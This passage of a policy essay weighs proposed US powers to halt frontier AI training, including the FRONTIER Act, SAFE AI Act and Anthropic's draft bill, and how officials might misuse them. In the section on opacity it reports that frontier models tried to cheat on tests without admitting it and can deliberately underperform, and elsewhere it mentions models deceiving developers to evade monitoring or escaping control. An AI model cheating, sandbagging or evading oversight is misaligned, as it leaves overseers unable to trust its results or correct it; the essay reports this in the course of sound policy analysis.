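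The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those whose training has only begun. The regulator could raise that threshold by a public rule but not lower it, so officials could not gradually extend the law to smaller companies. But as algorithms improve, increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold. An official could also raise the threshold to exempt a favoured company, though public comments on the rule would make that hard to hide.

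### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act would go further than a temporary halt. Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

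The secretary could also issue emergency halting orders, which Jacobs described as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That description is much broader than FRONTIER's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It would let the secretary act on dangers that are hard to count in casualties, such as a model that has learned to deceive its testers, but it would also give a judge less to measure the order against. The sponsors promise due process, but this would protect a developer as well as the July version of FRONTIER does only if it included a hearing and an expiry date.

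Under the draft's most unusual power, CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI in effect ban fully automated AI research and development, in which models would build their successors without people. No other bill in Congress directly addresses that danger. A company might do all such research in-house, so a power over the release of models would come too late to prevent it.

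A limit on growth is less drastic than a halt, so officials might use it more freely. It could also decide which company gets ahead of its competitors. Suppose two rivals each used 10²⁶ operations to train their latest model and want to use ten times as many for the next. If CAISI lets one increase its computing power fourfold a year and the other tenfold, the first has to wait about 20 months and the second only 12. The difference might be justified, for example by better security at the second company, but an outsider would have trouble telling that from favouritism. The slower company would also have a strong incentive to offer something in return for a higher limit.

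Limits on inputs would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, because an inspector can count chips and operations but there is no agreed unit of AI capability. A company could improve a lot on one test and not at all on another, so the choice of test would largely determine whose capabilities had grown too fast. A single published limit on inputs for all companies would be harder to abuse, although it would ignore real differences in how safely they work.

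Amodei proposed a simpler way to slow AI development in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators would have time to examine it. If a developer released a new generation every six months, the wait would lengthen its cycle by a third to a half. Amodei opposes a general pause.

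A fixed wait has an advantage over a discretionary order in limiting mission drift. It would end on a known date, so officials could not demand concessions for ending it unless the law also let them waive it. Somebody would still have to decide which models are "much stronger", and a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one. The wait would also delay harmless models as much as dangerous ones, since nobody would have to find that a particular model is risky.

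Amodei's plan also includes a government power to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. That power would need a precise trigger, a right of appeal and an end date, like the power in FRONTIER. Anthropic was slow to turn the idea into law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in October that the company was still working out "if or how" to convert Amodei's earlier proposals on pacing into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

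### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would test the model, and the government would decide whether to approve it. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising the Trump administration's current release reviews. Formalising them would at least make the rules public. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October.

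Licensing leaves more room for drift than emergency orders do, because an official can hold a company back by not acting. Under FRONTIER, a secretary who wanted to put pressure on a company would have to allege a catastrophe in writing and defend the claim at a hearing. Under a licensing law, the same secretary could ask for one more test, or just answer slowly. A company can sue over a refusal, but it is harder to prove that a six-week delay was unreasonable. A deadline for decisions would help, particularly if the law treated silence as approval, but then an understaffed regulator might let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

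The chip controls have already shown how much discretion officials can have over a licence. All three bills would give the new power to the Commerce Department, which also licenses chip exports and investigates imports for tariffs. The commerce secretary could be deciding on a foreign-owned company's model and on a tariff against that company's home country in the same week. The FAA, by contrast, does not set trade policy, so it cannot offer a trade concession.

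MONITOR's approval requirement would affect training only indirectly. A company might cancel an expensive run if it expected officials to refuse to approve the model's release. Or it might train the model anyway and keep it for its own researchers, as OpenAI did with the prototype it blamed for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September that would let the government block releases. The bill would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and they had published no text.

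### Private verifiers

MONITOR and FRONTIER both depend on private testers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about FRONTIER's predecessor, defends this choice by arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet. Researchers can attack a model and learn a lot, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Much of the best independent work comes from small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal requirement to hire verifiers would bring money and talent into the field.

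The July version of FRONTIER would require only the largest developers to retain a verifier, meaning those with gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could issue an order without a referral from the verifier, or ignore a referral. But the verifier's work could expose a pretext. If a verifier had spent months inside a company, seen the same tests as the government and found no imminent danger, the secretary would have to explain the disagreement at the hearing. Anthropic had nothing like this in June, when its best evidence was a review by an expert it had chosen itself.

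The verifier's credibility would depend on its independence from both the developer and the Commerce Department, and both are doubtful. The developer would hire the verifier, so a strict one might lose business. An official appointed by the commerce secretary would license it, so a verifier that contradicted the secretary might fear losing its licence. The July bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. A similar report on their independence from the Commerce Department would be just as useful.

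The verifiers' main standard is also loose. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would have them judge whether a company has reduced a model's risks enough that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh them. Weighing risks against benefits is sensible in principle, but a company could count American leadership or large economic gains as a benefit, and someone would have to decide how many expected deaths that was worth. The standard applies to the verifiers' assessments, not to emergency orders, so it is more likely to let through a favoured company's dangerous model than to support a halt ordered on a pretext.

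### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill in Congress that would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The bill puts into legal language a June framework in which Anthropic asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block or delay releases, as Quartz (2026) reported at the time.

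The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. These limits resemble FRONTIER's, but the procedure is very different. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A court order would last 45 days (Rijo 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

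The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. This would be the strongest protection against pretext in any of the proposals. An official could not shut down a model with a secret letter and leave the company to find a legal argument against it afterwards. The official also could not promise relief, except by withdrawing the petition, because the judge would make the final decision.

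Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this protection after the events of 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. But OpenAI or any other developer would get the same hearing, and Anthropic's benefit alone does not make the protection a bad one.

Florida is seeking a conditional halt to training through the courts, without any special AI law. It sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, Florida wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models unless it adopts independent safeguards.

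A lawsuit has some of the advantages of Anthropic's draft. A judge hears both sides, the case leaves a public record, and the losing side can appeal. But an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, as a general law would. Florida elects its attorney general, who may gain politically from suing an unpopular company. An injunction can last for years unless the judge sets an end date or later changes it. The parties can also settle. A settlement might reasonably include better protection for children, but it might also include money for the state or promises about what a chatbot will say, and a judge might approve those terms because both sides had agreed to them.

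Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, but it would not affect child-safety or civil-rights laws, so a state could still ask for restrictions on other grounds. FRONTIER's rule about using a single procedure applies only to federal officials, so it would not stop a state attorney general from suing.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics of AI regulation usually use the term to mean that large companies ask for rules they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic can pay for lawyers, evaluators and a three-month delay, but a start-up might run out of money. Slowing everyone down also benefits companies that are already ahead.

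The proposals mostly exempt start-ups. FRONTIER's heaviest duties apply to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, and Anthropic's draft has a revenue threshold of $500 million. Amodei is also unlikely to be seeking an easy life for Anthropic, because the government could use the power he is asking for against the company, and the administration has already acted against it twice.

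I don't think this fully answers the charge. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. They may sincerely share his worry, but fierce competitors would also benefit from a law that let them all spend less on the race. A good test is whether a rule gives the leading companies a say over their competitors. A fixed wait doesn't, but a growth limit that CAISI negotiates separately with each company might, especially if CAISI relied on the leading companies' engineers to tell it what was safe.

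Capture can also produce rules that are too soft, as the House committee said it did with Boeing. Several safety advocates make that complaint about Anthropic's draft. Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and the company they were checking could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER's licences would partly address this.

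### The charge of weakness

The other main objection to Anthropic's draft is that it would not let the government act in time. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser, of the research group AVERI, said a law overriding many state rules should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time".

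Cimino replied that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Its wording on state laws was "not precise enough", Cimino said, and the company would revise it and address some of the other complaints in later proposals. Mowshowitz accepted that a company need not put everything it wants into such a draft, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was offering these terms as a starting point as late as September. He inferred that the company would be roughly content with a compromise he now considers unacceptable.

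The one-sided instruction to the judge is a serious flaw, but Congress could fix it with one sentence. Requiring a court order would not necessarily be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the danger is urgent, sometimes before hearing the other side. Evidence is a harder problem. A judge could assess tests of a finished model with help from independent experts, but would struggle to assess a prediction about a model halfway through training. If the government must prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and the judge need not defer to its experts, the government might lose the cases in which an early halt would do the most good.

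FRONTIER has drawn a milder version of this criticism. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, describes it as "still a visibility bill at heart". The bill would make companies disclose what they are doing and give the secretary strong power to intervene in an emergency, but neither version sets binding federal safety standards. A company could be careless for a long time without presenting an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Binding standards would let officials require repairs earlier, so they might need the emergency power less often.

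The SAFE AI Act would have such standards, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the limits on growth would start around July 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. However, CAISI is small and would need that time to hire evaluators and write the standards.

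The commerce secretary, however, would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For well over a year, the secretary could have the bill's most drastic power while most of the system for judging a model's danger was unfinished. A company that received an order during that period might have no government standard to cite and no resident evaluator who had seen its tests. Congress could reduce the risk by making early orders expire after a few weeks and requiring an outside technical review before any renewal.

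## Opacity, leverage, secrecy and rarity compared

Six powers that officials have already used, and the two bills with the most detailed procedures for a stop, compare as follows.

| Power | Trigger | Who outside can check it | Leverage | Secrecy | Relief | Revenue | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | "Unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | Anyone can form a view, but courts rarely do | Can block most dealings with foreigners | Public declaration | President's choice | Over $130 billion before the tariffs ended | 77 emergencies by September 2025 |
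| Section 232 | Imports threaten national security | Anyone, but the law does not define security | Tariffs with no cap | Public order | Product exclusions until 2025 | Tariffs | Often since 2018 |
| Chip export controls | A chip's performance, or a risk named in a letter | Anyone with a data sheet; hardly anyone for a letter | Access to the Chinese market | Public limits, mostly secret licences | Licence | 15 percent, later 25 percent | Constant |
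| Supply-chain label | A supplier might sabotage military systems | Judges, afterwards | Loss of defence customers | Public label; reasons emerged in court | Pentagon's choice | None | Once against an American company |
| June 2026 order | Models might reach foreign military intelligence | Very few people | Two newest models off the market | Secret letter, soon leaked | Commerce secretary's choice | None, but a promise of computing power for tests | Once |
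| FAA grounding | An official's opinion that air safety requires it | Foreign regulators, accident investigators | A whole fleet | Order published within days | Published repair, the same for every operator | None | Rare for fleets; constant for smaller orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident, such as loss of control | Appeals court, afterwards | Shutdown; fines up to $20 million a day | Report to Congress; evidence exempt from disclosure | Secretary's choice, no end date | None, but no ban on payments | Not law |
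| FRONTIER Act (July) | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Private verifiers, then a hearing and courts | Halt to development; fines up to $10 million a day | Congress gets every order | Conditions in the order; 90-day limit | None | Not law |

The six powers that have been used are too few to show which feature causes mission drift, especially since critics picked most of them because they had drifted. They do rule out secrecy or a loose trigger as a complete explanation. IEEPA and section 232 probably drifted furthest, even though presidents used both in public. The FAA has the best record, even though its trigger is the loosest in the table. All three powers that raised money concern trade.

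### Opacity: who can check the finding

Perez separates the question of what evidence justifies a stop from the question of whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Discussions of a "kill switch" tend to merge the two. Both questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because anyone can see that a passenger is trapped and anyone may press the red button. For a training run, the evidence would be partial test results on an unfinished model. The company would hold most of them, and few people outside the industry could interpret them.

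The model may also make the evidence unreliable. Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat, and that none reliably admitted it. Researchers have also shown that models can deliberately do badly on tests. This makes it hard for an honest official to judge a model, and it lets a dishonest one treat bad results as proof of danger and good results as proof of concealment, an argument nobody can refute. A developer could face this argument in practice, because the AI Kill Switch Act would treat concealment of a capability as grounds for an order even if it caused no harm.

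A technical trigger can still restrain officials more than a familiar phrase like "national security", which is widely understood but can't be applied strictly. Officials used section 232, a national security power, to put tariffs on kitchen cabinets. Under the July version of FRONTIER, they would have to explain how a particular model could contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Although few people could check that explanation, many would notice if it were missing. An official who wanted a tariff concession or a friendlier chatbot would not always be able to explain plausibly how the model could, for example, help someone make nerve agents.

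However, the most precise part of FRONTIER does little to prevent a pretext, because it only determines which models the law covers. That part is a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which an auditor can check against the number of chips and how long they ran. Whether officials may halt a covered model depends on a forecast of fifty deaths, and two honest experts could disagree about the probability of those deaths by a factor of a thousand. The chip controls had a similar weakness, since their exact thresholds left the important decisions to licensing officials.

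Judges can sometimes spot flaws in a technical finding without being engineers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A judge could similarly ask whether officials had tested a particular AI model or had assumed that it resembled another one.

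Perez recounts that the department then withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first order. An official who loses in court because of poor reasoning can issue a new order with better reasoning, and the company stays halted in the meantime.

The number of people with independent access to the evidence seems to matter most. The FAA's emergency trigger is only an opinion, but engineers in several countries can examine the same wreckage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Government assessors would be independent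 of the companies, but to expose a pretext they would also have to be independent of the official who signs the order.

A private auditor who had followed a model through training could say whether an official's account matched the test results. This may help, but only if the auditor is free to speak and does not depend on the same official for future work. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

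### Leverage: what a halt would cost

Only a few companies train frontier models, and they depend on even fewer for their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The information about the two independent companies' suppliers comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

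| Developer | H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 90 percent range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mainly Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
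| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Largely SpaceX's own data centres |

The first three developers used nearly three quarters of the total for all five, by the median estimates. The ranges are wide enough that the ranking could be wrong, but the number of companies is clearly small. An official could affect most frontier development in the United States by writing to three companies.

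Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, so an official who wanted to stop one of them could instead pressure the cloud company that supplies it. A cloud company with many government contracts might give in sooner than the developer, and the developer might then have no order to challenge in court.

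No published figure gives the cost of an idle training cluster, but OpenAI's budget indicates the scale. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly $137 million a day. In 2025 it divided its computing power about equally between serving customers and research, including training. If that split still holds, a complete halt to research and training would idle about $68 million of computing a day. Over the 90 days a final order under FRONTIER could last before renewal, that comes to about $6 billion.

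A narrower order would cost much less. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that is still true, stopping every final run would idle less than $34 million worth of computing a day, and the company could use many of the chips for other work. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100 equivalents could train dozens of models at GPT-4's scale at once, so stopping work on one model need not halt the rest of the company's work.

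A complete halt might cost OpenAI more each day than the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million, which suggests that most of the pressure on a developer would come from the halt itself. An official's offer to lift the halt would be worth tens of millions of dollars a day, not counting lost customers.

Some of the damage would also outlast the order. During the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico. Deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to a study that Perez cites. The oil was still there afterward, but a halted AI developer's best researchers might have joined a competitor by the time the order ended, and its customers might have signed contracts elsewhere.

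With this much at stake, officials may not need to issue an order. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. Canada approved the Gulfstream jets within weeks of a threat that the FAA never carried out. A successful threat leaves no finding for a court to review, so a law with good procedures for orders might do little about threats.

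But leverage has limits, partly because the government needs these companies. Military and civilian agencies use their models, as do allied governments and many of the country's largest employers. Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars over its dispute with the Pentagon and still kept its two restrictions. CEPA notes that the June shutdown hurt network defenders and angered Europeans. Companies may not believe an official who threatens another shutdown to get a small favour.

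A stop order would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips and depend on their models for revenue, while Google and Meta have other businesses that bring in money and can use the chips. This makes a stop power more useful for singling out an independent developer than for controlling the whole industry.

A halted company would probably argue that the order helps China. CEPA says that Chinese competitors gained ground from the June episode, and customers who lose a service without warning have good reason to look for another provider. But Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a halt of a few weeks would not end the United States' lead in hardware. A lot of American capacity is also outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*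 finds that the top developers use less than half of the total. The argument would therefore be weaker than it sounds against a justified order, and a company could not rely on it to defeat a pretextual one.

High leverage seems to make bargaining more likely. In the chip deals and the settlement over Fable 5, the government got something in return for relief. In both cases, the company was losing heavily and one office could end the loss. The 737 MAX grounding also cost Boeing a great deal, but its published conditions left little to bargain over. So the size of the loss matters most when an official can choose the terms for ending it.

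### Secrecy: what publication would reveal

Some of the evidence behind a stop order ought to stay secret. A full account of a jailbreak tells others how to repeat it, and a description of how a company stores its weights could help a thief. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. If officials found that a model in training could break a cipher that banks rely on, they could hardly publish the method before the banks had replaced the cipher.

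The evidence that would expose a pretext is mostly about other companies. A dangerous test result looks more like a pretext if three rival models got the same result and officials left them alone. In June, Anthropic could partly make this comparison itself by giving the same task to publicly available models. It could not have done so with a rival's unfinished model, which only the rival and perhaps the government could test.

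A developer under a training halt would therefore need its competitors' trade secrets to prove that officials had singled it out. Those competitors would have good reasons not to share them, and one of them might have made the complaint that led to the halt. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for withdrawing a model worldwide on "third-party claims". Relying on such claims would be a worse problem during training, because the developer could neither see the accusation nor run the same test on the accuser's model.

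The June order was also a secret letter. Secrecy can keep chip buyers from stockpiling before a restriction starts. That reason hardly applies to a training halt, because the company learns of the order at once and has nothing to stockpile. Officials may still need to hide how they reached a finding, but they rarely need to hide that an order exists, its legal basis, or how many other models they tested.

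Rasser proposes public and classified assessments, with mandatory unclassified findings. That is sensible, but an official could fill the public version with vague phrases. A more useful check would have someone outside the department see the complete results for every comparable model and publish a yes-or-no answer on whether officials treated the models alike. Competitors could keep their secrets, and a halted company would learn whether it had grounds for a lawsuit.

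Even complete openness would not prevent mission drift. Presidents publicly announced the IEEPA tariffs and the section 232 tariffs on cars. The China tariff exemptions were public too, and Fotak and colleagues still found signs of political favouritism in them. Openness let researchers find that problem several years after the decisions.

Publicity can make a bad order worse. Hegseth's announcement frightened Anthropic's customers although his ban on them had no legal basis, and an official who wants to be seen punishing a company needs publicity. Keeping an order confidential for two or three days might let officials correct an honest mistake before their reputations were at stake. After that, secrecy mainly protects the official, because the company's customers will have noticed that something is wrong.

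### Rarity: practice and attention

An unusual order attracts attention. Four members of Congress asked for the evidence within six days of the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a customer sued within eleven. The annual renewal of an old sanctions emergency gets far less scrutiny. If officials halted a training run only once in ten years, they could expect many reporters to ask why.

But people can notice an order without being able to judge it. In June, nobody could compare the evidence with what Commerce usually required, because Commerce had no usual practice. By contrast, one British train operator, Greater Anglia, recorded 219 deliberate misuses of passenger alarms in 2018, according to figures Perez cites. Staff who see that many cases learn what a false alarm looks like, and the law provides for fines. An AI regulator would have no such experience when it faced its first pretext.

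Frequent use has its own dangers. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar, long-standing problem. The chemical release that followed killed four workers. Frequent use similarly weakened the word "emergency" under IEEPA. A regulator that issued stop orders every week could probably issue a few bad ones unnoticed.

Smaller measures are one way to get practice without constant shutdowns. Rasser proposes four steps: a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, possibly narrower access and more detailed logging for a moderate risk of misuse, temporary restrictions for a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. If such a scale had existed in June, Commerce would have had to explain why it skipped the first three steps.

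Car regulators already work this way. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits. When the federal regulator found a problem with Tesla's Autosteer feature, it recalled two million cars through a software update, and the cars stayed on the road. Lawyers can compare new decisions with these cases, and taking every Tesla off the road over a missing alert would look grossly disproportionate.

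But smaller measures are also easier to misuse. A demand for extra logging could annoy an unpopular company for months without costing it enough to justify a lawsuit. The narrow sanctions that made IEEPA routine were mostly reasonable, yet they still made a much larger step look ordinary. The FAA's experience is more encouraging, probably because its routine work stays within air safety. Regular use of a power helps expose misuse when the power has one purpose, but may hide it when officials can use the power for almost anything.

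Incident reports could provide some comparisons even without any orders. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If officials halted one company over such an incident, a judge could ask what they had done about the other incidents on file. But companies might report less if they thought a report could be grounds for a halt.

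Rare use also makes it hard to keep a skilled staff ready. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that testing before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to do it. CAISI has had about $30 million in total since 2024, which Rasser puts at roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. To prepare for rare emergencies, he proposes testing every major model regularly. Officials could then check a specific alarming claim within 72 hours, because they would already have results to compare it with. For a model in training, the nearest baseline would often be the previous model, which is better than nothing but might not cover the new ability.

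### An illustrative calculation

If real emergencies are rare, justified stop orders will be too. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a real emergency justifying a halt to a training run arises in 2 percent of years, and that officials catch it and issue an order 90 percent of the time. They would then issue 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 justified orders a year, or 1.8 a century.

Suppose also that officials are tempted to use the power for some other purpose in 30 percent of years, and that they try it every time. If a fraction *p* of these pretexts pass review, there will be 0.3 × *p* pretextual orders a year. The share of all orders that are pretextual is then:

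share = 0.3*p* ÷ (0.3*p* + 0.018)

| Pretexts that pass review | Pretextual orders per century | Justified orders per century | Pretextual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 15 | 1.8 | 89 percent |
| 20 percent | 6 | 1.8 | 77 percent |
| 6 percent | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.6 | 1.8 | 25 percent |

So pretexts make up less than half of all orders only when fewer than 6 percent of pretexts pass. Medical tests for rare diseases have the same problem. So few people have the disease that even a fairly low false-positive rate makes most positive results false.

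The break-even point is the yearly chance of a justified order divided by the yearly chance of temptation, here 0.018 ÷ 0.3, or 6 percent. Catching every real emergency would raise it only to 6.7 percent. If temptation arose in 60 percent of years, it would fall to 3 percent. But if AI became dangerous enough for real emergencies to arise in 10 percent of years, the break-even point would rise to 30 percent, and review could be much less strict before pretexts outnumbered justified orders.

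We don't know what fraction of pretexts would pass review in practice. Two courts ruled on the Pentagon's label for Anthropic and disagreed, and in aviation none of the first 24 requests for a quick review succeeded. This evidence is thin, but it doesn't suggest that American reviewers would stop 94 percent of pretexts involving a danger they had trouble understanding.

The calculation ignores that some tempted officials would resist, particularly if they expected a reviewer to catch them, so the true number of attempts should be lower. The table also omits threats that work without an order, which high leverage would make more common. Finally, the model treats every order as either justified or pretextual. The June order was probably a hurried overreaction, which is neither, and an official can have both a good reason and a bad one.

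The share of orders that are pretextual can also mislead when orders are rare. At a pass rate of 2 percent, a quarter of all orders would be pretextual, but there would be only about one pretextual order every 167 years. A country might reasonably accept that in return for a power that works.

Most seriously, the calculation ignores the harm of a missed emergency. Suppose that a stricter review lets through 2 percent of pretexts instead of 50, but is so slow or demanding that officials stop only 45 percent of real emergencies instead of 90. The pretextual share of orders falls from 89 to 40 percent. Over a century, officials issue 14.4 fewer pretextual orders and miss 0.9 more emergencies. The stricter review is worth having only if a missed emergency is less than 16 times as bad as a pretextual order.

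Missing an emergency of the kind that justifies a stop power would probably be far more than 16 times as bad as a pretextual halt. The halt could cost a company billions of dollars, while the missed emergency could kill thousands of people or more. A halted company can restart its chips, but Barnett classes the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

Strict review need not cause missed emergencies if it comes after the order instead of before it. Officials could stop a run at once, and the order would lapse within days unless an independent reviewer upheld it. On the figures above, ten days of a complete research halt would idle at most about $700 million of OpenAI's computing. That would be a large loss if the order were a pretext, but small compared with the damage from a real catastrophe.

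## Which secondary uses are most likely

Industrial policy looks like the most likely misuse of a stop power over American developers, followed by competitive advantage. Both can grow out of an order that was justified at first, and a halted company has little legal recourse against either. The First Amendment is a much bigger legal obstacle to content control, although a company might quietly change its model to please officials. Trade leverage is the least likely misuse of a purely domestic power, but it could become the most likely if the power reached foreign developers. This ranking is based on few precedents, and the first two could easily be in the reverse order.

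### Industrial policy

Suppose an official halts a training run because the model helped testers design a pathogen. The developer removes the dangerous material from the training data and shows that the model has lost the ability. The official is encouraged but wants to see more "commitment". The developer then announces that it will build its next data centre in a state the president hopes to win, and a week later the order ends. Nobody has put a demand in writing, and the developer won't sue over its own offer.

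The nearest precedent is the government's share of revenue from chip sales to China, which also began as a deal with companies that needed permission. The government could next take equity in the AI companies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic was staying out. The order against Anthropic's models came a week later, but no public evidence connects the two, and the jailbreak explains the timing better.

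OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). That report appeared on 2 July, while OpenAI was still limiting GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. The proposal was public before that request, so it was probably not a payment for permission. But if a company gave equity in the same week it received permission, an outsider would have trouble telling whether the equity was a public-spirited gift or a payment.

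The threat of a halt alone would rarely be enough to make a company give up an equity stake. A 5 percent stake in a developer worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion. A complete research halt would idle about $68 million of OpenAI's computing a day, so it would have to last about two years to waste that much. Officials are more likely to get smaller concessions, such as an order for American-made chips, unless the company fears that a halt would let competitors overtake it.

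Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises conflicts of interest. A government that owned part of one developer would profit from halting the others. Owning 5 percent of every leading developer would remove that motive, but the government would then lose money whenever it halted any of them. It would also have a reason to treat start-ups that compete with them harshly.

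Public ownership has supporters on the left and the right, and it might be a fair way to share the wealth from AI. Adam Thierer opposes it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control. Congress could settle that dispute with a vote, so a safety official should not settle it by collecting shares in return for lifting an order.

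The law does little to stop a government from attaching unrelated conditions to permission to resume training. A developer could challenge a condition in court as unrelated to the danger, but by then it has usually agreed to it. The Treasury or a favoured region benefits, as does a rich developer, which can pay to resume training sooner than a poor one.

### Trade leverage

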